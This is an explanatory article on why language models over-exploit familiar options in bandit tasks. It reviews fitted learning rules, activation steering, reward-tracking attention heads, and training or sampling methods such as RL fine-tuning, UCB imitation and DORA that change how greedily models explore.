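If a model can identify a better option and still not choose it, something in how it gets from the reward history to a choice must favour the familiar option. Some researchers look for this bias by fitting a simple learning rule to the model's choices. Others examine or alter the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the prompt.

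### A learning rule with two settings

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* cast DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. Each visit yielded 100 gold coins or nothing. In one version of the task, both planets paid with probability 0.25. In the other, X paid with probability 0.75 and Y with 0.25. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in each version, under four sampling settings with temperatures from 0 to 2. The models could answer with only one token, so they could not reason in writing.

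When the planets were equally good, people in an earlier study split their visits about evenly. The models almost always started with X and then settled on one planet. In 90 to 97 per cent of runs at temperature 0, they made at least 80 per cent of their visits to a single planet.

To explain this, the researchers fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of trial-and-error learning in psychology. It gives each option a value V, which starts at 0. After each trial, only the chosen option's value changes:

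V_new = V_old + A · (r − V_old)

Here r is the reward (1 for coins, 0 for nothing) and A is the learning rate. With A = 0.2, the value moves a fifth of the way towards the latest reward. A softmax rule then turns the two values into a probability of choosing X:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · [V(X) − V(Y)]))

A higher inverse temperature τ makes the choice greedier, as in annealed softmax. This parameter describes the agent's behaviour, whereas the experimenter sets the sampling temperature.

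The fitted learning rates were low, averaging between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperatures were almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. The one clear exception was 0.93, for Gemini at temperature 2 with unequal planets. The researchers concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck produces a lasting preference.

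Suppose A is 0.2 and X gives a reward on the first trial. The table shows how likely the agent is to choose X again, as long as Y has never given one.

| Results from X so far | V(X) | P(X) at τ = 5 | P(X) at τ = 20 | Purely greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one win | 0.20 | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| one win, one loss | 0.16 | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| one win, two losses | 0.13 | 65% | 93% | 100% |
| one win, five losses | 0.07 | 58% | 79% | 100% |

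A purely greedy agent never leaves X after that single win. The same lock-in occurs in the two-action example with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. A low learning rate also helps preserve the habit, because each loss lowers X's value only slightly.

### Does the fitted model reproduce the choices?

The table also shows a problem with the fit. Even at the ceiling of 5, a value gap of 0.2 gives X a probability of only 73 per cent, which is far from deterministic. A planet that gives a reward on a quarter of trials has an average value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is 0, the fitted rule would switch to it on about 22 per cent of trials.

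At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3 per cent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. An agent with τ = 5 would need a value gap of about 0.7 to stay 97 per cent of the time. With the more realistic gap of 0.25, τ would have to be about 14.

The cap of 5 therefore probably distorts the results for equal planets. The learning rates are in doubt too, because once τ reaches its limit, only changes in A can account for further persistence. The researchers describe the high inverse temperatures as genuine, but they also suggest testing other models to see whether the wrong model caused the ceiling. The cap matters less with unequal planets, because X's value is then about 0.75 and τ = 5 already makes the probability of choosing X about 98 per cent.

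In the version with unequal planets, X was both always the better planet and the one the models tended to choose first. An agent that named X on every trial would choose the better planet 100 per cent of the time without learning anything, so Gemini's 98 per cent at temperature 0 is weak evidence that it learned from rewards.

### Reward-seeking or plain repetition

An agent that stays on a poor planet after a loss may be repeating its choice regardless of reward, or it may be a greedy learner that has won there before. We cannot tell which from the low switching rate alone.

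Calculating how two simple agents would behave when all planets pay equally often narrows the possible explanations. A purely greedy learner that starts with X and chooses at random until one planet pays has three losses on average before its first win, and it switches after half of them. It then stays put through the remaining losses, about 72 in a run of 100 trials. A repeater that ignores rewards and has a constant 2.25 per cent chance of switching on each trial would switch as many times per run as an agent that switches after 3 per cent of its losses and never after a win.

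| Chooser | Switches per 100 losses | Runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, temperature 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, temperature 0 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | 9 | 90% |
| Purely greedy learner | 2 | almost 100% |
| Constant repeater | about 2 | about 40% |

The constant repeater fails because it can switch at any time, so in many runs it splits its visits between the planets. DeepSeek and Gemini must have done most of their switching early. The greedy learner also ends up on X in 62.5 per cent of runs, close to the 61 per cent of Gemini's visits that went to X.

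The greedy learner does not fit perfectly, because in about a third of runs DeepSeek and Gemini switched at least once after the opening trials, when a greedy learner would nearly always have settled. The calculation also does not rule out a habit that strengthens with every repetition, like the frequency bias in the smallest Gemma model, since that would also concentrate the switches near the start. The public trial records could help distinguish the two explanations, because a greedy learner should settle on the first planet that gives a reward, whereas a pure habit should form on either planet regardless of its rewards.

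Another approach is to fit a rule with a separate term for repetition. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* gives each arm the score

average + φ · uncertainty + ρ (only if it was the last choice)

and applies a softmax to the scores. A positive φ means that the agent seeks out arms it is unsure about. The repetition bonus ρ is in reward points, so ρ = 5 means that the agent treats the last arm as if it paid 5 points more. The table gives estimates from a four-armed task in which the average rewards drift around 50 points.

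| Chooser | Uncertainty weight φ | Repetition bonus ρ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | −2.8 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | −6.6 | 12.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| UCB | −10.0 | −2.5 |

If the results are taken at face value, both language models strongly tended to repeat their choices when they reasoned little, and stopped when they reasoned more. DeepSeek-V3 did not show this pattern, as its bonus was near 0 either way.

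These estimates can misrepresent how an algorithm chooses. UCB has the most negative uncertainty weight in the table, although its formula rewards uncertainty. The researchers also fitted the rule to a purely greedy algorithm on a two-armed task and obtained a repetition bonus (ρ) of 12.5. That algorithm has no preference for its last choice and repeats it only when the same arm still has the highest average, so a large ρ can be a sign of greediness.

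A fitted model can predict an agent's choices well without explaining them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a rule that repeats one arm predicted choices reasonably well in a task where the better arm changed halfway through. The rule ignores rewards, so it cannot explain why an agent would move to the newly better arm. A stricter test is to simulate the task with the fitted rule and compare the simulated runs with the real ones.

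In at least one experiment, a model clearly learned from rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B make two left-or-right choices in a row, with a reward only after the second. A reward-learning rule fitted its choices much better than a repetition rule (a misfit of 2,729 against 5,745), and the repetition rule did worse than chance. However, the researchers chose the actions at random in the first 7 of 30 rounds, so the model could not settle on one path before seeing the others.

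Early rewards could also have a lasting effect because the agent gives them more weight. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, include such a "stubborn" memory in a model of how agents gather evidence about four buttons, although pressing a button in their task provides information without any reward. They sometimes block a button, which forces an agent with a favourite to reveal its next preference. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, they also found internal activity that tracks the quantities in their fitted model, but this result is only a correlation.

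### Why a higher temperature does not direct exploration

Sampling at temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. If a model gives X a probability of 0.97 and Y 0.03, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.85 and 0.15. Y's probability rises by the same amount whether the model has never tried Y or has already found it worthless 50 times. UCB's bonus, by contrast, is larger for options that have been tried less often.

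Gemini did worse at temperature 2 when the planets were unequal. It left X or Y after 51 per cent of losses, but also after 32 per cent of wins. The share of trials on which it chose the better planet fell from 98 to 65 per cent, and its average number of wins fell from 74 to 50. The researchers attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 per cent of all answers. Visits to the worse planet account for most of the drop in wins.

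A higher temperature may not make a model's choices more random when the model reasons in writing. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, had Mixtral-8x7B choose repeatedly between two buttons whose rewards both averaged 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The model wrote a short thought before each press. In most runs it soon committed to one button, and higher temperatures made little difference until they made its answers invalid.

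To see why, the researchers stopped the model after each token of its thought and had it finish the answer 20 times from that point. Early in one run, individual words shifted the probability of pressing each button. By step 17, the thought had no effect on the choice, so random variation in its wording produced different justifications for pressing the same button.

### Raising action entropy from inside the model

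Rahn and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations z at the end of each prompt and generated 25 answers to estimate the entropy H of the next action. From these they computed a steering vector:

u = (1/Z) · sum of H · (z − average z in that run)

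Z is the sum of all the entropies. The vector points towards the activity that accompanies uncertain choices. Subtracting each run's average removes whatever is specific to that run, and the researchers found this step essential.

Adding a multiple of the vector at layer 16 while the model wrote its answer substantially raised the entropy of its actions and made it much less likely to commit early to one button. Its thoughts also contained more words such as "variance" and "uncertainty". A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model's activity. A vector computed from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

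The steering intervention directly affected bandit choices, which is good evidence that an internal state helps cause early commitment. But steering raises entropy, so it can make choices more random without making them better informed. The experiment also had only two buttons, so the results don't establish whether steering would lead a model to choose untried options from a longer list.

### Internal signals that follow reward

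To repeat rewarded actions, a model must connect each reward in the prompt with the action that earned it. It can do this through attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and tokens with larger weights have more influence.

*Reward Is Enough* looked for attention heads that track reward in Qwen3-32B. The model wrote several versions of a story, and the prompt listed the earlier versions with rewards of 1 or 10. In the last 32 layers, 597 of 2,048 heads showed a statistically significant correlation between attention and reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-reward versions and others to low-reward ones.

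These are correlations from a writing task. The high-reward stories were presumably also better written, so an attention head could be responding to the text rather than the reward beside it. Attention to a failure is also ambiguous, because a model could use the same information to avoid the failed version or to copy it.

Interventions in other tasks provide stronger evidence. In Llama 3 70B, Demircan and colleagues found an internal feature that follows prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what a learner would expect (r − V in the Rescorla–Wagner equation). Switching this feature off made the model worse at the two-choice task, while switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like those of a reward learner. The model therefore used the feature to learn, but the experiment did not test whether the feature also causes greediness.

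Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave five open models a list of eight earlier outputs with scores in prompt-rewriting tasks. Higher-scoring outputs gained more probability than lower-scoring ones, and the effect vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores. They then altered the attention heads that respond most to scores. Halving the output of these heads weakened the link between score and probability by 31 to 42 per cent, and increasing it by half strengthened the link by 15 to 23 per cent. Making the same changes to randomly chosen heads changed the link by at most 4 per cent.

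### In-context learning as an implicit policy gradient

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a theory of how such heads could work. Policy gradient methods train a model by making its outputs more likely in proportion to their rewards. The theory holds that attention can produce a similar shift while the model reads the prompt, without any change to its weights. In a simplified single-layer model, the activity h from which the model chooses its output becomes

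h_new = h + (η/N) · (r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + r_N y_N)

where y₁ to y_N are the vectors that represent the N earlier outputs, r₁ to r_N are their rewards, and η sets the strength of the effect. The researchers prove that attention can compute this sum, not that trained models do so in exactly this way.

They did not apply the theory to bandits, but it is simple to work out what it predicts. Assume that each button has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and that the model initially finds all buttons equally likely. The score of a button, which determines its probability, then rises by

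η × (the button's share of past presses) × (its average reward)

A button therefore gains from having paid well and from having been pressed often. For the five-button example, the two factors multiply as follows.

| Button | Share of presses | Average reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.108 |
| red | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| yellow | 0 | none | 0 |
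| orange | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.100 |

Green scores slightly higher than red, so the prediction is not strictly greedy. Yellow's product is zero because it has no reward to multiply. If the agent presses red five more times and receives 0.5 each time, red's average stays the same, but its share of presses triples, so its product rises to 0.30. With η = 10, red's probability increases from 33 to 82 per cent, while yellow's falls from 12 to 4 per cent.

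The theory therefore predicts that the probabilities sharpen after reward, and sharpen further as the agent repeats itself. This resembles the observed pattern, in which models stop trying new options after a few steps. The effect is limited because a button's share of presses cannot exceed 1. The theory does not specify a value for η, so it cannot predict how strong the concentration should be. Reward can also make the probabilities more even at first, if the model starts with a strong preference for one button and the reward comes from another.

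With negative rewards, the equation lowers the scores of tried buttons and leaves untried ones at 0, which makes exploration more likely. This matches the effect of reward sign that Austin and colleagues found. But the prediction depends on a simplified form of attention. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version with softmax attention, the kind that real models use. It replaces each reward with a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves those weights unchanged, so this version cannot explain the sign effect.

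The softmax version explains repetition better. If all rewards are equal, each past press has the same weight, so a button's score rises only with its share of presses. Tried buttons then score higher than untried ones even when the rewards carry no information. This fits the experiments in which an action became more likely merely because it appeared in the prompt.

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support the link between score and probability but do not test these predictions, because they did not measure entropy or the probability of untried options. A direct test would record a model's probabilities for ten buttons after histories with the same presses but different rewards, then repeat the measurement with the score-following heads turned down. If those heads cause greediness, turning them down should raise the probability of the untried buttons.

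### Do models decide too early?

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) propose that the order in which models process information limits their exploration. They used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average, compared with 25 for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for GPT-4o and 177 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

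The researchers estimated how much each player's choices depended on uncertainty and on empowerment. Uncertainty was higher for elements the player had used less, much like the bonus in UCB. Empowerment measured how many new elements an element was likely to lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. In models without reasoning training, choices depended mainly on uncertainty and almost not at all on empowerment.

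In Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest signal for uncertainty was in layer 2, and the strongest predictor of the model's choice was in layer 1. Empowerment was clearest in layer 72 of 80. Pan and colleagues infer that the model may settle on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

The layer results are correlations. An early signal that predicts the choice need not mean that the choice is final, because a model runs through all its layers before it produces a token. The researchers also intervened on individual features. Strengthening them did not help. Switching off the empowerment feature made the model use empowerment even less. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of its answers invalid, which shows that the feature matters for playing the game at all but provides little evidence about exploration.

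The study did not use bandit choices, and its models were almost the opposite of greedy, since they favoured the elements they had used least. They were weak at choosing which new combinations were worth trying. A higher temperature led them to try more new combinations, but most of these failed. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) comes closer to explaining when a model stops exploiting. It identifies directions in the activations that predict when a model searching its memory for words or concepts will switch, with activity that builds up before the switch. This is also a correlation found outside bandit tasks.

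If late processing is the problem, written reasoning could help, because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers with its earlier conclusions already in the text. o1's success is consistent with this, and so is DeepSeek-R1's roughly human performance. But these models were also trained differently from the others, and prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step and reflect on past attempts did not significantly improve its results.

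## Training and prompting experiments that change greediness

Most of the experiments so far used models as their developers released them. Researchers have also tried to change how greedily models act by training them on bandit problems, adding rules to the task, or moving the final choice outside the model. A change that makes a model explore more gives a clue to why it explored too little before.

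### Reinforcing the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B with RL fine-tuning. They supplied no examples of good play. The model wrote its own reasoning, and the training reinforced whatever reasoning led to high rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. The model plays 16 bandits for 50 steps each, producing 800 outputs that contain reasoning and a choice. The program draws the bandits from a pool of 512, so the model can't succeed by memorising which colour pays.
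2. Each valid choice earns the button's reward. An output with no valid choice costs 5 points.
3. For each output, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline. The result is the advantage, A, which is positive if the rest of the run went better than expected.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

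The training objective limits how far each adjustment can go:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) − 0.05 · KL

Here ρ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a successful output more than 20 per cent more likely in one round does not increase the objective any further. KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and the last term penalises that drift.

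Because the advantage includes later rewards, training can credit an exploratory press for the good button it uncovers, but the signal is weak. Suppose an agent has found a button with an average reward of 1 and has 45 steps left. A new button is better only 16 per cent of the time, so the exploratory press usually loses reward. Even if one press revealed the new button's average exactly, the expected gain from trying it would be only about 2.7 over the rest of the run. Medium noise alone gives the sum of 45 rewards a standard deviation of 6.7, so training needs many runs to detect the benefit of exploring.

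### Effects on coverage and frequency bias

After 10,000 updates, the 2B model tried fewer buttons than it had before training. By 30,000 updates, the share of buttons it tried had risen from the original 40 per cent to 52 per cent with ten buttons, which still left nearly half untried. With 20 buttons, the share rose by 13 percentage points.

Schmied and colleagues do not explain the early fall. The penalty for invalid answers may account for a little of it. The untrained model gave about 1.6 invalid answers per run, and some of the random presses that replaced them landed on new buttons. Training soon eliminated those presses. The model may also have learned to repeat a high-reward button before it learned that exploring increases reward later, because repeating is rewarded immediately.

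The 2B model's main fault was frequency bias, so training could increase its coverage without making it less greedy. In histories with at most ten repetitions of one action, training cut its choices of the most frequent action from 70 to 35 per cent. Choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8 to 35 per cent, so choices of the best action so far, the greedy ones, must have risen from about 22 to 30 per cent. When one action had been repeated many times, the model still mostly chose it. Across all histories, the share of frequent choices fell from 96 to 67 per cent.

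The training results don't include the 27B model, which is the clearest case of greediness. The evidence on whether training lowered the 9B model's regret is mixed. Schmied and colleagues report in the main text that it did, but they note in the appendix that the untrained version did better in the main medium-noise comparison. They suggest that the trained model's extra exploration may have lost more reward than it could recover in 50 steps. That explanation is plausible with 20 buttons but fits less well with ten, because without noise, trying all ten makes up for the lost reward by about step 30.

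Lower regret is also weak evidence of better exploration, because this training improves other skills too. In noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, it raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. In a film-recommendation task where the best choice depends on the user, the model improved from roughly random to about the level of a UCB algorithm.

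### Forcing, rewarding and randomising exploration

Schmied and colleagues compared seven additions to the ten-button task:

| Addition | How it works |
|---|---|
| Try all | The program presses every button once before the model takes over |
| Exploration bonus | During training, a button that is new in that run earns 1 extra point |
| Random presses | The program picks a random button on 10 per cent of steps |
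| Shuffled labels | The buttons' names change places at every step |
| History summary | The prompt adds each button's number of presses and average reward |
| Self-correction | The model reviews its first answer and then answers again |
| Self-consistency | The model writes 16 answers, and the program derives one choice from them |

Trying every button first brought the largest improvement and lowered regret in all three Gemma models. The models could evidently use the rewards well once they had seen them, so a large part of their problem was failing to gather information. Trying every button first also means that each one appears once in the history, which leaves less room for frequency bias at the start.

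However, a greedy model that tries every option once behaves much like the textbook Greedy algorithm, which does well in short runs. *When Greedy Wins* reports that in a similar task with five arms, Greedy and UCB both averaged a reward of 0.91 over 50 steps, but Greedy abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. So a good result after 50 steps doesn't show that the Gemma models would return to a button after one unlucky draw.

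The exploration bonus raised the trained 2B model's coverage from 50 to 70 per cent and brought its regret closer to UCB's. In the earlier example, an agent with a button that averages 1 loses 1 point on average by trying a new one. The bonus exactly offsets that loss, so the model no longer has to learn the value of exploring from 45 noisy rewards. Ordinary training evidently taught the model less than it could learn, and the weak reward signal is a likely reason.

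Random presses helped only slightly. They should raise coverage from 40 to about 64 per cent over 50 steps if the model's other choices stay the same. But they often hit buttons that the model has already tried, and they may land on a good button too late for the model to use it much. The researchers tried other rates of random pressing and found it hard to get enough coverage without high regret.

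The other four additions had varying effects on coverage. Each tests a possible cause. A summary should largely solve the problem if it comes mainly from miscalculated averages, and a second look should catch the greedy choice if it is a slip. Neither stood out the way trying every button did. Taking the most common of 16 answers could even increase greediness, because a button with a 70 per cent chance in each answer would nearly always win the vote. The researchers also tried drawing from the 16 answers at random.

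### Reasoning length and imitation of UCB

Written reasoning was essential to the RL fine-tuning. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model to answer without reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Limiting each output to 16 or 64 tokens had a similar effect, because the model learned to write short rationales that did not help. Doubling the usual limit of 256 tokens brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model, and its outputs grew longer during training. With the doubled limit, however, a single run of 50 steps can take about 25,000 tokens.

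Reasoning could help by giving the model room to list the buttons and compare them. It could also help by adding variety to the choices that training learns from. A model that almost always answers "red" rarely tries another button, so training has few exploratory presses to reinforce.

An experiment with supervised fine-tuning favours the explanation based on variety. The researchers recorded 32,000 UCB runs, or 1.6 million choices, and trained the model to imitate them. One version of the data contained only the choices, and the other added worked calculations and sentences such as "We have not yet selected all actions." Both versions brought regret close to UCB's, so the model could learn to explore from examples without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning without reasoning may have failed because the model seldom made exploratory choices on its own.

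The result is narrow because the model was given a vast number of examples of the same kind of task it was tested on. Schmied and colleagues expect RL fine-tuning to work better on unfamiliar tasks, but they did not test this.

### Earlier attempts to supply UCB's knowledge

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, had already tried to give models the information that UCB uses. They also built the collection of bandit tasks that includes the coloured buttons. Besides raw and summarised histories, they tested prompts that listed each action's average reward and exploration bonus, the two terms of its UCB score, so the model only had to add them and choose the action with the highest total. In other versions, they put five sample UCB runs in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on UCB's choices.

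Each set-up was compared with all the others across 16 tasks. Its win rate is the percentage of those comparisons in which it earned a significantly higher reward.

| Set-up | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summarised history | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Both terms of the UCB score | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Sample UCB runs, best version | 50.2% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning on UCB runs, best version | 65.6% | – |

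UCB won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons. Fine-tuning put the smaller model, Flash, ahead of Pro, and the improvement carried over to harder tasks. After training on easy tasks with five actions, Flash won 48.4 per cent of comparisons on hard tasks with 20 actions, compared with 34.0 per cent for Flash with a summary and no fine-tuning.

Giving Flash the UCB terms in the prompt instead of a summary barely changed how much it explored. Nie and colleagues measured how evenly it chose among actions in the same way as Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In the 20-action tasks, Nie and colleagues' figures imply that Flash had tried its least-chosen action about 0.5 times on average after both 500 and 1,000 steps. At least one action therefore remained untried after 1,000 steps in more than two-fifths of the runs. UCB had tried its least-chosen action seven or eight times by then.

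The 1,000 steps gave Flash ample time to try all 20 actions, unlike the 50 steps in the coverage study. Flash was also given the exploration bonuses, so poor arithmetic can hardly be the main reason it didn't try them all.

### When training makes a model greedier

*When Greedy Wins* compares several kinds of training on the same models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The main task has five arms, with the same distribution of average rewards and medium noise as the button task. The prompt summarises the history, and the model reasons before it answers. Training runs last 50 steps and test runs 300. The researchers used three reward designs for RL fine-tuning:

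- **Bandit reward:** the noisy reward that the chosen arm returns.
- **Regret-based reward:** a score from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best, based on the true averages: (μ(a) − lowest μ) / (μ* − lowest μ). This removes luck from the training signal.
- **Imitation reward:** 1 if the model picks the arm that UCB would pick after the same history, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is up to the model.

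A fourth group of models was trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 32,000 UCB choices with the calculations written out. The table gives the results for the 7B model over 64 test runs. A suffix failure here means the agent never chose the best arm from step 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward | Steps on the best arm | Greedy frequency, first 50 steps | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0% |
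| Bandit reward | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 4.7% |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 6.2% |
| Imitation reward | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the average reward but also introduced suffix failures, runs in which the model stops choosing the best arm at some point and never returns to it. The untrained model always came back to the best arm, but it also kept returning to poor ones. Training made it commit to one arm sooner, which helped in most runs and hurt badly in a few. Comparing only average regret would miss those few runs.

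The differences in suffix failures come from only a few runs. Of 64 runs, 9.4 per cent is six and 4.7 per cent is three, so the gap between the imitation-trained model and UCB could easily be chance. The rise from none to six is less likely to be chance, because a split that uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if the two agents were equally prone to failure.

The smaller model started from the opposite position:

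| Agent | Steps on the best arm | Greedy frequency, first 50 steps | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B | 33% | 86% | 12.5% |
| Bandit reward | 49% | 81% | 7.8% |
| Regret-based reward | 57% | 78% | 1.6% |
| Imitation reward | 71% | 82% | 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81% | 84% | 9.4% |

The untrained 3B model was greedy early on, and training made it slightly less so. All the trained models, large and small, ended with a greedy frequency between 78 and 85 per cent, close to UCB's 83. Training therefore corrects a model's exploration whether it starts with too little or too much. This reconciles the results with those for Gemma 2 2B, whose low coverage rose somewhat with training.

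The trained 7B models also did well with ten arms, although they were trained on only five. They did worse when the arms' true average rewards were closer together, between 0 and 1, and the rewards were noisier. Early rewards are then a less reliable sign of which arm is best, so a model that commits quickly is more likely to settle on a worse one. The model trained on plain bandit rewards, the least greedy of the four, did slightly better than the others in this setting.

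### A version of UCB that gives up on actions

The imitation-trained 7B model didn't simply copy UCB. In 98 per cent of its written reasoning, it used a different formula:

score(a) = average reward of a + C · √( log(N(a) + 1) / N(a) )

This formula replaces UCB's t, the total number of steps, with the number of times the action has been tried. An action's score therefore stays the same while the agent tries others, instead of slowly rising as it does in UCB.

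Suppose action A returned 0 on its only try and action B, tried at all other steps, averages 0.5. With C = 0.5, the value the researchers used for UCB, the scores are as follows while the agent stays with B.

| Steps so far | A, under UCB | A, under the model's formula | B, under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

UCB goes back to A at the eleventh step, but the model's formula never does, because B's score cannot fall below its average of 0.5. If A is the better action, the agent keeps missing it, as it would under the Greedy algorithm.

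The imitation reward gave the model little incentive to learn the correct formula. UCB chose the greedy arm in 83 per cent of the first 50 steps. Most of its other choices were the five needed to try each arm once, which leaves only about three exploratory choices in the remaining 45 steps. On UCB's own histories, a student that tried every arm once and then always chose the arm with the highest average would match UCB on about 93 per cent of those 45 steps. UCB becomes greedier as its bonuses shrink, so late in a run, rewarding imitation is almost the same as rewarding greedy choice.

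Arithmetic errors made this worse. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct UCB formula, but it often got the logarithms and square roots wrong and so picked the wrong arm. *When Greedy Wins* suggests that training then penalised the model's use of the correct formula because of these errors. The model also did not always follow its final formula, and when it deviated, it picked the greedy arm more than 86 per cent of the time.

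Supervised fine-tuning kept the model closer to UCB's actual choices but could lead it to act against its own calculations. A 7B model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made simple arithmetic errors when rewards were negative. In one task with high noise, it also failed 78 per cent of the time to choose the arm with its highest calculated score. Lowering the average rewards by 1 increased this to 89 per cent, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44 per cent.

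### Did training cause the original greediness?

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) suggests why training might make agents greedy. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often learn a fixed way of acting and then struggle to explore and adapt in a new task. Training on a range of tasks should encourage exploration, because the agent has to learn how to solve unfamiliar tasks quickly.

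The bandit experiments satisfy that condition, since the best arm differs from one training bandit to the next. The 7B models in *When Greedy Wins* became greedier anyway, so varying the tasks is not enough to prevent greediness. The length of the training runs probably matters too, because an agent that practises for only 50 steps seldom incurs the full loss of reward from abandoning a good arm.

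These experiments don't establish where the greediness of released models comes from. Schmied and colleagues and *When Greedy Wins* both started from models already tuned to follow instructions. Comparing these models with their versions from before that tuning would show whether the tuning makes them greedy.

### Why the untrained 7B model explored

The untrained Qwen2.5 7B chose greedily on only 49 per cent of its first 50 steps. This seems to contradict the coverage study, in which the same model and related models stopped trying new buttons early.

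The choice of measure does not explain the contradiction. *When Greedy Wins* does not report coverage, but the model returned to the best arm after step 50 in all 64 runs, so it must have tried that arm in every run. An agent that settled early on two or three arms would have missed the best arm in some runs.

The number of arms is a better explanation. When the researchers gave the untrained 7B model ten arms instead of five, the share of its choices that went to the best arm soon stopped rising, which they interpret as the model committing to a worse arm. This is much closer to the behaviour in the coverage study, which also used ten options.

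The summarised history may also have helped, but it is not enough on its own. Gurjar and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 7B five arms and a summary, and it had suffix failures in 90 per cent of 20 runs. They had the model answer without reasoning at temperature 0, and the best arm was only slightly better than the rest. The lack of reasoning most likely explains the difference, since GPT-4 also needed both a summary and written reasoning to explore well in 2024. No experiment has varied the number of arms, the summary and the reasoning separately for this model.

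### Exploration without retraining

Gurjar and colleagues developed DORA Explorer, which changes how a program selects an action and leaves the model's weights alone. The model lists several candidate actions in a single answer, because asking for one action many times tends to produce the same one. The program gives each candidate a score:

s = 0.8 · (average log-probability of its tokens) − 0.2 · (variance of those log-probabilities)

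It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The score favours actions whose tokens are all likely under the model, and penalises actions with a few very unlikely tokens, as these actions are often malformed. The program then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the candidate's score. In the bandit tasks, the inverse temperature λ rises during the run from 0, where all candidates are equally likely, to 40, where a candidate that scores 0.1 more than another is about 55 times as likely to be picked.

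| Task | Suffix failures, temperature 0 | Suffix failures, DORA | Regret, temperature 0 | Regret, DORA | Regret, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 arms, 500 steps | 90% | 0% | 90.0 | 28.7 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5 arms, 200 steps | 90% | 0% | 36.0 | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 9 arms, 500 steps | 95% | 5% | 131.3 | 45.9 | 30.8 |

DORA makes the agent try a wide range of options at first, much as trying every button does, and then relies on the model's own preferences. Its success with five arms suggests that those preferences follow the rewards fairly well once the history contains enough rewards. The improvement with nine arms is less impressive because the textbook Greedy algorithm had a regret of 46.7, almost the same as DORA's.

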